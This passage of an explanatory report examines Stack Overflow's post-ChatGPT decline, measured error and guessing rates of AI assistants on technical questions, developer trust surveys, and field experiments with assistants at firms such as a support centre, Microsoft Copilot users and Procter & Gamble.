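The site effect accounts for permanent differences in size between sites. The week effect accounts for anything that moved all the sites together, such as a holiday. β measures the extra change at Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The logarithm makes this a proportional change, so large and small sites can be compared.

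The estimate of β was −0.163. Since e<sup>−0.163</sup> is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than it would otherwise have had, averaged over six months. (Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage gives 16%, which is slightly too high.) A version of the model with a separate estimate for each week shows the effect growing as people took up ChatGPT and levelling off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The raw fall was larger, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000, or a third. The comparison sites must therefore have lost roughly a tenth of their posts in the same months, since 0.9 × 0.75 is about 0.67.

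These findings assume that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have followed the same trend as the other sites. Nobody can observe that, but the sites had followed similar trends during 2022. The result also held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend and when they used data starting in 2019.

The researchers call the 25% a lower bound because the comparison sites were only partly shielded from ChatGPT's effects. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, and some mathematicians may have found it useful. Any posts those sites lost as a result would narrow the measured gap. By May 2024 Stack Overflow was down to 30,000 posts a week. The researchers did not extend their estimate that far because Russian and Chinese programmers had good models too by then and AI had improved at mathematics, which left no valid comparison.

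"Posts" includes both questions and answers. The erosion claim starts with questions, and their average fall was 10%, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Much of the early loss was in answers, especially from people who had posted often. The researchers suggest that answering brought less recognition because fewer developers were on the site.

The results by programming language are the best evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. Python and JavaScript were among the languages whose activity fell most. Across 69 languages, those with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, tended to lose more activity (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT was trained on more code in those languages, so it was presumably better at them. Unfriendly moderation is unlikely to have driven away Python users in particular just as ChatGPT came out.

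The losses were not confined to beginners, either. The table converts the estimates for each group of users into percentages.

| Earlier posts by the same author | Change relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar result in votes, using each post's score five weeks after it appeared. The share of bad questions barely changed, though it should have fallen if ChatGPT had taken mainly those. The share of good questions rose briefly, while the share scoring zero fell. The pattern for answers did not change.

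### Who left first, and with which questions

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied the same events with data from October 2021 to March 2023. They used a synthetic control, a constructed comparison series that estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT. They estimated that posting fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks, close to the other result.

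The two studies conflict over newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall in posts by new users, while the table above shows only a small one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noticed the conflict but left it unresolved. The results may differ because first-time posters also became scarcer on the comparison sites, which would cancel out of one estimate but not the other.

Burtch and colleagues also examined developer communities on Reddit and found no evidence of decline there. They suggest that Reddit's social fabric protected it. ChatGPT could presumably answer a programming question from Reddit as well as one from Stack Overflow, so people on Reddit seem to have wanted something besides the answer. A team that eats lunch together is probably more like Reddit than Stack Overflow in this respect. This is mildly encouraging for workplaces, but the data cover only four months, when the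 chatbot was still fairly weak.

In a working paper that Knowledge at Wharton summarises, Neha Sharma and Simin Li looked at the type of question instead of the type of user. They analysed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted one as novel if its combination of tags, the labels for its topics, had never appeared before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Sharma and Li call this "selective substitution". These figures imply that users had been asking about 80,000 questions on existing topics and 43,000 novel ones a month, and that the net loss was about 7%, fairly close to the 10% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found for questions alone.

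Selective substitution can be consistent with the unchanged votes. Thousands of people may share a routine question and vote for it, so ChatGPT could have taken many common questions without changing the average score. Novelty also differs from difficulty, since by this definition a beginner's question about combining two obscure tools is novel and an expert's very hard problem in plain Python is routine.

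The worked example in the first section assumed that an assistant would take most of the routine questions and leave most of the hard ones to people. Sharma and Li's results fit that assumption for the first months of ChatGPT, but they don't match what happened later. Novel questions have almost disappeared from Stack Overflow too, although Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that "the space that remains is where problems haven't been solved before." Even if every question on the site in September 2026 had been novel, there would still have been about 98% fewer novel questions than in early 2023.

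### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

Users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026 and 808 in October by the 24th, which put October on course for about 1,000. The number of questions fell faster each year, by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, when users asked 108,981.

Published counts for individual months often differ. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, but PPC Land and KIberblick, which both used the Data Explorer, give other numbers.

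| Month | PPC Land, data to early August 2026 | KIberblick, data to 24 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Deleted posts explain part of this. The Data Explorer counts only questions that still exist, so a month's total usually shrinks as users and moderators delete questions. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August. About a week later it was 1,304, according to *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个* (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu, and by late October it was 1,175. Questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall since 2014 is probably a little steeper than the published one.

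The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 went up, which deletion can't explain. Moderators can restore questions, but they are unlikely to have restored hundreds from a single month. A change in which posts the database counts as questions, or a copying error, seems more plausible.

A figure of 6,866 questions for December 2025 has also circulated. That would be too high for a count of surviving questions, which were declining and numbered only 6,040 in September. It may include deleted questions, as a chart on the blog wiert.me does. If so, users and moderators had deleted about 44% of the month's questions by the time of the 3,862 count, which is plausible on a site known for closing questions.

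The much lower figure of about 300 questions a month almost certainly comes from a partial month. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported it on 5 January, using data that ran into the new year. PPC Land gives a total of 2,910 questions for all of January, or 94 a day. At that rate the site would have reached 300 early on 4 January.

By every Data Explorer count, Stack Overflow received between 77% and 82% fewer questions in December 2025 than in December 2024.

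### How much of the fall was AI

Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI, because the site was already declining and a moderators' strike in 2023 disrupted it further. This warning is fair for the raw series but applies less to the estimates from the first six months, because those data end in May 2023 and the strike began in June.

Moderation explains the slow decline before ChatGPT much better than the collapse after it. Before ChatGPT, the number of questions took more than eight years to fall by about half. It then fell by 84% in two years, and by a further 95% between December 2024 and September 2026. Nobody has suggested that moderators became much harsher in 2025. But years of having questions closed probably made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative that didn't reject questions as duplicates.

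Another explanation is that the site had already answered most of what people wanted to know. It holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, so a programmer with a common problem often didn't need to post. A full archive would also reduce questions most in popular languages, which matches the results by language. But an archive fills up gradually, and this one was already huge in 2016, when the site received a record 2.18 million questions. Duplicates were also a small share of posts, about 3% according to an estimate cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

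Users' move to Discord, Reddit and GitHub's discussion pages also began too early and was too slow to explain a fall of this size, though some of the missing questions may well have gone there. A loss of answerers could have made the decline self-reinforcing, because people who expect no reply have little reason to ask.

Developers mainly attribute the decline to AI. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses to its annual survey, and 64% of those who answered the relevant question said they visited less often for simple questions. In the company's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work. Stack Overflow recruits respondents largely through its own channels, so the surveys probably miss many people who have left the site altogether.

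Reading has declined less than asking questions. In the 2025 survey, 82% of respondents still visited Stack Overflow at least a few times a month, and 25% visited daily, down from 42% in 2023. About 35% said they sometimes visited because of problems with AI.

Some of the remaining users do not regret the fall in questions. TylerH (2026), who has helped curate the site for more than a decade, wrote that about 1,400 questions a month was too few for the site's long-term health but tolerable, and that 200,000 had been far too many to look after. He thinks the average question has improved a little because people now take their low-effort questions to AI. He estimated that the remaining volunteers would need about a century to sort through the backlog.

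### Selling the archive

Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in June 2021. In a 2023 post, Stack Overflow predicted that generative AI would create more developers and so bring more users to the site. By 2024 it was earning money from AI through a paid service that lets AI companies use its questions and answers to train and improve their models. It had agreed to supply Google first and then OpenAI.

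Stack Overflow also sells software for asking and answering questions inside companies. Its chief executive told an audience at OpenAI that firms were combining one of these products, Stack Overflow for Teams, with OpenAI's models to build assistants that draw on their own knowledge. A new version of that product, now called Stack Internal, came out in September 2026. It collects what a company knows, records where each piece came from and calls in an expert when something needs checking.

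In October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community responded to headlines about the site's death, arguing mainly that people still use its knowledge but reach it through AI tools (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). This is true of the old answers, but it leaves open who will write new ones. The company is experimenting with a site where AI agents share solutions with each other, but it is still in beta.

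Stack Overflow's contributors objected to much of this. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the site had in effect banned answers written with it. The ban got 5,249 more votes for than against, a record for the network's discussion site. In May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop policing AI-written posts. By 22 June more than 70% of Stack Overflow's moderators had gone on strike. The strike ended in August, after the company agreed to let moderators remove posts that showed strong signs of being written by AI.

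AI may have been only the trigger for the dispute. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) examined 2,070 messages about it and interviewed 14 people. They blame years of worsening governance, in which the company stopped discussing decisions with its volunteers and instead informed them of what it had decided. An earlier quarrel began in 2019, when the company dismissed a long-serving moderator who had questioned a new code of conduct.

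The OpenAI deal brought a second protest. The announcement got 1,065 more votes against than for. Some contributors deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish, and moderators restored the text. The licence on the site's content requires anyone who reuses it to credit the author, and contributors complained that models trained on their work don't credit them. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one wrote. Scholtz and colleagues found that almost all the comments about credit and payment were hostile. But their close reading covered only 81 posts by well-established users, so it can't show how many people stopped contributing for this reason.

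Like the technicians at Xerox, Stack Overflow's contributors had worked for recognition. Some asked for money only after the company began selling what they had written. An employer that feeds its experts' advice into an assistant without crediting them could face the same demand.

### What went with the questions

Stack Overflow's decline is strong evidence that people are asking AI assistants instead of other people, at least in one profession and for one kind of question. This substitution is the first step in the argument that assistants erode the networks through which tacit knowledge spreads. But Stack Overflow held codified knowledge, and its users were asking strangers. A programmer who stops posting there may still ask colleagues as often as before.

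The clearer loss is to the public record. KIberblick points out that a thread carried a date, other people's objections and perhaps a note that the fix had stopped working in version 3. An AI agent's answer stays in one person's chat history, so five members of a team can ask the same question and get slightly different answers. Assistants can learn about new tools from documentation and source code, which may make up for some of the missing threads. Wikipedia's loss looks mild in comparison. According to PPC Land, its human visits fell by 8% in a year, and its editors don't need a reader's question to write an article.

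Strangers did pass on some of what a good colleague would. An answerer might add a warning about a different version of the software, like the senior engineer's warning about the billing run. Several former users complained on Slashdot about replies such as "why would anyone want to do that?" These replies were often just rude, but sometimes they were a clumsy form of what *More Than an Answer* calls help in reformulating the problem, which an overly agreeable assistant may not offer. Still, newcomers and answerers could not watch each other work on the site.

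Stack Overflow's decline may have hurt the people who wrote answers more than those who read them, because explaining a solution to a critical audience ought to teach the person explaining it. But the studies of the decline measure posts, votes and active users, and none tests whether answering made anyone a better programmer. Any such benefit can't have reached many people directly. PPC Land cites a 2013 study in which only 8% of users had answered more than five questions.

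The best evidence on how those few emerged is a preprint by Junlei Du and four colleagues at Beijing Normal University. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), they studied seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, where many experts began by asking basic questions and later answered other beginners. On the sites whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, with little change among committed regulars. In Lave and Wenger's terms, people still arrived at the edge of the community, but fewer moved towards the centre.

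Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Huxiu attributes such departures to AI-written text making it less clear who deserves credit for expert work. Ching's finding is hard to reconcile with the stable regulars in the preprint and the smaller losses among the most frequent posters in early 2023. But the studies cover different sites and periods, and someone can remain active while posting much less, so the findings could all be right.

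If newcomers no longer stay and experts also leave, Stack Overflow will eventually run out of people who can answer questions. That would not necessarily leave the profession with fewer experts. A newcomer who asks one question and never returns may have given up programming, or she may be learning faster from an assistant than she would have from strangers. How fast she learns from the assistant depends partly on how often its advice is right.

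## How reliable assistants' technical advice has been since 2023

When programmers began taking their questions to ChatGPT, about half of its answers contained a mistake. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University measured this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), using 517 Stack Overflow questions balanced between popular and little-read ones and between those posted before and after ChatGPT's release. Some asked about a concept, some how to do something, and some why a piece of code was failing. The researchers put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model, and checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials.

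The study found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. This standard was strict, since an answer with one wrong statement might still have solved the problem. But many errors were serious. In 54% of the wrong answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, one programmer wrote that the "file upload area" of a web page wasn't working, meaning that the upload option didn't appear. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths, while the human answer was to give the input field the right identifier. About 36% of the wrong answers contained factual errors, such as links that didn't exist, and 28% contained faulty code. (An answer could have several kinds of error.) Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, which a computer rejects at once. Most of the rest were faulty logic or misuse of a software library, which are harder to notice.

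ChatGPT did worse on obscure and recent questions. It made errors in 45% of its answers to the most-viewed questions and 58% of its answers to the least-viewed. This fits Stack Overflow's decline, in which activity tended to fall most for the languages with the most public code.

### Readers who missed the mistakes

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones without being told which was which. They could run the code and consult documentation, but they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They failed to spot a wrong answer 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. The 77% is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions wrong.

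Several participants said the thorough, well-organised explanations had convinced them. "It feels like it's trying to teach me something," one said. Participants who knew the topic were not reliably better at spotting errors, though 12 people are too few to show whether knowing the topic helps.

In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues counted words associated with risk, such as "danger". They concluded that people warned of a solution's side effects more often than ChatGPT did. Counting words is a crude way to measure this. The new engineer in the first section got this kind of warning when her colleague told her about the billing run.

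Some of the human answers on Stack Overflow were also unreliable because they were out of date. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when posted, and only 20.5% were ever updated. Kabir and colleagues didn't publish an error rate for the human answers, so their 52% for ChatGPT has no exact human equivalent. However, the 12 programmers rated the human answers as more correct, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

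### Where the early models failed

In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, a study from Polytechnique Montréal, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) tested two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Meta's small, free LLaMA-2-7b, on 768 questions. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled the accepted human one, with 1 as the closest match. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and LLaMA 0.62.

These scores do not measure accuracy. One LLaMA answer scored 0.89, but its code returned the wrong half of the data. A GPT-3.5 answer correctly said that the task was impossible but scored only 0.10 because it went on to suggest alternatives.

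In the study, the largest group of questions where the models strayed furthest from the human answer concerned frameworks and libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on. The models handled popular features well but did badly on unpopular ones and on conventions that everyone in a community followed but nobody had clearly documented. In one case, users couldn't log in with a valid password because the program had failed to scramble the password when it created the account. GPT-3.5 mentioned passwords and account creation but didn't identify the cause. The laser builders who worked from a circuit diagram had failed for a similar reason, since the information they had was correct but lacked the important detail.

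Some people went back to asking humans after ChatGPT's suggestions failed. In the five months after its release, users mentioned ChatGPT in 2,193 of the 578,115 questions they posted, or fewer than one in 250, though others may have tried it without saying so. Da Silva and colleagues read a sample of the questions that mentioned ChatGPT and found that the most common complaint was that its suggestions hadn't worked. One person who asked about time zones got working code from a human, along with a warning that the library ChatGPT had recommended was obsolete.

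### How often current models guess

Results for GPT-3.5 are very weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated Kabir's study with current models, partly because testers have moved on to harder tasks. In one newer test, an AI agent has to find the cause of an outage from a company's alerts and system records, and in another it has to write a change that a software project's maintainers would accept.

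The best recent evidence on plain questions and answers comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis of factual recall in software engineering, science, health, law, business and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It answered 79% of the questions correctly, whereas the best result was 57% when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the leader. These numbers understate the improvement, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions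 in October that had become too easy.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gives a wrong answer to half of those questions and declines or partly answers the rest, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

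Claude Fable 5.2 answered only about 12% of all the questions wrong, but its guessing rate was about 57%. It got 79% right and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so about 12% must have been wrong. The remaining 9% were partly right or not attempted. The guessing rate is the 12% it got wrong as a share of the 21% it didn't get fully right.

Other leading models guess much less often. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. A low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly, since it can get one by declining to answer nearly all of them. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

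The rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed 92% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 51% of the time.

In everyday use, assistants probably make fewer mistakes than this on technical questions, because they can often search the web or run the code before answering. A test of recall is a better guide to how often they are wrong when they can't do either.

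### Public, internal and unwritten answers

AA-Omniscience covers facts that are recorded somewhere. At work, what an assistant can do depends heavily on where the answer is. Some answers are public, in official documentation, textbooks or old Stack Overflow threads. Others are internal, in the institution's own wiki, code or records. The rest are unwritten, and only people know them.

Assistants now answer public questions well, but for internal questions they need access to the institution's documents. A grounded assistant typically searches these documents for passages that resemble the question, and a language model writes an answer from the best matches. This can go wrong if the search misses the right passage, the model misreads it, or the passage is out of date.

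GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, measures how well models answer questions about 100 long professional documents, where the evidence may be spread across text, tables, charts and footnotes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had met all the experts' criteria on 33.2% of the tasks. That score makes the models look worse than they are. The test has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If each document came with one task, and the chances of meeting each criterion were independent, a model could meet 92% of the criteria and still complete only a third of the tasks perfectly. An answer that meets 12 of 13 criteria is often very useful, but the one it misses could concern an exclusion in a footnote that changes the decision.

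GDP.pdf also gives the model the right document, which a grounded assistant has to find. Uber's bot had to find the right document and answer from it, and in 2024, with much weaker models, it was helpful only about half the time. Better models can't do much about documents that are out of date. Users of a huge public site updated only a fifth of its obsolete answers, and the share may well be lower on a company wiki with a few dozen readers.

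A search can't retrieve an unwritten answer. Nobody had written down the warning about the billing run, so a search would have found the deployment guide instead. Even if the senior colleague had added the warning to the wiki, the search might have missed it, because the new engineer was asking about a failed deployment and the page was about month-end billing.

An AI agent with wide access to the company's systems could recover some of this. It might find that the billing run uses the same database and infer the danger, or find Marta's name in the script's history. This makes the boundary between internal and unwritten knowledge less fixed than it was in 2023. But an agent can only work from traces people left. If Marta and the finance team agree over lunch to move the billing run, the agent can't take the change into account until one of them updates the schedule or records the decision.

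The guessing rate may matter most for questions whose answers aren't written down. The most helpful reply to many of them is "I don't know, ask Marta", and a model that tends to guess is less likely to give it. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this directly, so we don't know how the models compare inside a company.

### How far developers trust the answers

Developers seem to use AI roughly as these limits would suggest. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% said they asked AI when looking for answers, but coworkers were the most popular source of specific answers, at 72%, ahead of the code (63%) and documentation (60%). Among those who used AI in development, 67% generated code with it in areas they already knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, work that would include the failed deployment.

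The survey also asked 14,304 people how much they trusted what AI produced at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow counts everyone with any degree of trust in AI to get 87%, and compares this with 31% in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. Earlier surveys showed trust falling. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code in 2025, down from 43% a year before. Trust may well have recovered since, because the models have improved so much,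 but these surveys can't show by how much.

The condition that nearly half of them chose, being able to check the output easily, is harder for beginners to meet. A senior engineer may see at a glance that a fix is wrong, while a junior one may have to run it, and even then the fault may not show. Yet a smaller survey in March 2026 found that early- and mid-career developers might turn to AI first, while experienced developers still started with technical documentation. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) also reports that lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, for 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly ones. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, so most still had another source to check it against.

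### When a bad answer leads back to a colleague

Better assistants could weaken a knowledge network more than poor ones did, even while everyone's work improves. Bad advice does immediate harm, but it also gives people a reason to go back to their colleagues, and good advice removes that reason.

People who get bad advice from an assistant turn to a colleague only if they notice that the advice is bad. The table roughly estimates how much this matters for 100 questions, assuming that people miss 39% of wrong answers, as Kabir's participants did, and take every other unsolved question to a person. The cautious assistant is hypothetical. It answers only half the questions correctly but has the 4% guessing rate of the most careful Gemini models. The table counts partly right answers as unanswered.

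| Assistant | Right | Wrong and missed | Wrong and noticed | Unanswered | Questions that go back to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in 2023 | 48 | 20 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Cautious assistant | 50 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 49 |

The rows come from different tests with different marking, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. Moving from the ChatGPT of 2023 to Claude Fable 5.2 cuts unnoticed mistakes by three-quarters and halves the number of questions that go back to a person. The cautious assistant does the least harm, but it leaves nearly half the questions unanswered and sends by far the most back to a person, so a company might not keep it for long.

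The last column is also probably too high in every row, because someone who notices a mistake may rephrase the question, search the web or try another model before interrupting anyone. Programmers were already posting much less on Stack Overflow in early 2023, when the free ChatGPT was wrong this often, so an assistant doesn't have to be very reliable before people stop asking strangers. They may be slower to stop asking colleagues, who know things about the company that no public model could.

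As assistants improve, the questions people still take to colleagues should increasingly be those whose answers aren't written down. Beginners have the most to learn from those conversations, which supports the rival chain. But the engineer with the failed deployment thought her question was routine, and a current assistant would very likely have answered it correctly.

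## Field experiments with assistants inside firms, 2020 to 2026

An assistant trained on the work of a firm's best people might pass on some of their skill along with its answers. An American software company tested this two years before ChatGPT. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent diagnosing the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents through about three million chats as the company introduced an AI assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* cites this rollout as evidence that assistants spread tacit knowledge.

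### How the best agents' methods reached the rest

The best agents had habits that were hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. This took time early on but kept them from solving the wrong problem. The assistant's developers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model further on past chats, each labelled with results such as how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could learn the patterns from these examples, so nobody had to explain what made those agents good.

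During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

Agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. This is a difference-in-differences estimate that relies on agents getting access at different times. Managers chose who went first and may have favoured strong agents, but an estimate based on when each team first got access was no lower. The least skilled fifth gained 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become reliably more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

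New agents improved much faster with the assistant. All of them started at about 1.8 problems solved an hour. Agents who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it, and were solving more than three after five months. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found that the lowest-rated service agents gained the most in customer ratings.

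Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. This change is bigger than it looks, because even the same agent's messages from before and after getting the assistant scored only about 0.67. But simply pasting in the assistant's suggestions would produce the same result.

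The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common topics and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the most common problems, such as password resets, and the model's training data contained few examples of the rarest. The company had often dealt with the moderately rare problems, but any one agent had not, so without the assistant a newcomer would have needed to find a colleague who had seen the problem before.

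### What agents could do when the system failed

On the morning of 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages like this to test whether agents had learned anything or were just relying on the tool.

During outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished chats 15 to 25% faster than they had before they got it. They were hardly any faster if the outage came one month after they started using it, but clearly faster after three months, as one would expect if they were learning gradually. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who often ignored them were no faster, even after months. The researchers think agents learned by trying replies they wouldn't have thought of and seeing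 how customers responded.

The evidence is encouraging but not very strong. Chats were only 10 to 15% shorter when the system was working, a smaller reduction than during outages. Taken literally, this would mean that agents did better without the assistant. More likely, chats during outages were easier, or there were too few outages to measure the effect well. The researchers knew only how long each of these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem, so short chats could reflect rushing rather than skill. Because the test compares agents with their own earlier work, it leaves out those who had the assistant from their first day, who are the most at risk of never forming the skill.

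Agents in this company got little help from other people, so the assistant had little to replace. They worked alone. A manager met each of them once a week but could review only a few chats, and often just told the agent to work faster without explaining how. Beginners with good colleagues nearby would have had more help to lose. These agents also kept doing the work themselves, unlike the surgical trainees who ended up watching because of the robot. Agents would lose that practice if a company let today's much stronger models handle whole chats.

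Agents probably did lose some contact with more senior people. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and this fell by almost a quarter, which may have meant fewer chances for agents to learn from a manager stepping in. But attrition among agents with less than six months' experience was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%. Some of this difference may be because the company gave the tool to people it expected to stay. If the effect is real, more agents may stay long enough to become experts.

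If the best agents increasingly copy the assistant, it may have fewer new solutions to learn from in the long run, because the developers used those agents' chats to train later versions. These agents followed more of the suggestions over time, even though their own chats got slightly worse. The study found no sign of a loss in later versions yet, as agents who started with one gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. One manager said that some contact centres already had skilled agents reviewing the suggestions and writing better ones.

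### When one colleague in eight has the tool

Office workers have more colleagues to lose touch with than support agents do. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, document and video meeting programs. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. For six months they tracked how the workers spent their time, but they did not see what anyone wrote.

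Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. These regular users also finished documents with several contributors three days, or about 25%, sooner. They were no faster at finishing documents they wrote alone, and they spent as much time in meetings as before.

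Regular users did not reply to fewer emails or attend fewer meetings, as we would expect if AI made people withdraw from their colleagues within months. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than about 6% in the number of email threads they replied to, or of more than two minutes a week in meetings. But the email results count only threads that workers replied to, so they would not show whether workers started fewer threads because they had stopped asking colleagues questions.

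Regular users also gained four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. The software couldn't detect conversations at someone's desk, so it is unclear whether users spent any of that time with colleagues, as the rival chain requires.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone has an assistant. Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, and only about one in eight of the typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot. The rest called meetings and sent questions as usual. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between people with more Copilot users around them and people with fewer, but even in the first group, only 37% of colleagues had it on average. One person with an assistant can change how she reads her email, but she can do little alone to shorten meetings, which others must agree to end sooner, or to change how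 her department shares knowledge.

### One person with AI against two without

Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, usually develops new products in small teams that combine research and commercial staff. Its executives complained that it was hard to get the two groups into the same meeting. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether an assistant could substitute for a colleague from the other group. 791 of the company's professionals spent one day in 2024 working on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each side, and with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing which experimental group they came from.

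The table shows the average quality of each group's proposals in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) and the share of those proposals that ranked in the top 10% overall.

| How people worked | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| In a pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| In a pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

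One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 would lift a mid-ranked proposal past about 14% of the others. That gain may be a little inflated, because proposals written with AI were more than twice as long and the experts may have been impressed by their length.

Adding a partner raised the average quality score of a proposal by 0.24 without AI, but by only 0.02 with AI. A second person may still be worth paying for, because pairs with AI produced proposals in the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with AI. This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

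Without AI, research staff working alone proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but when they used AI, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Among people who didn't usually develop products, working in pairs without AI hardly improved their proposals, while working alone with AI improved them by 0.32.

Participants used expertise from outside their own field with the assistant's help, but nobody tested whether they could still do so without it the next day. In many proposals, the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences. A researcher who spends a day with someone from marketing also learns whom to call next time, which helps keep the group's transactive memory (its shared knowledge of who knows what) up to date. A researcher working with the assistant got a marketing view but no such contact. The pairs were also random, so colleagues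 who had worked together for several years might have beaten the assistant more easily.

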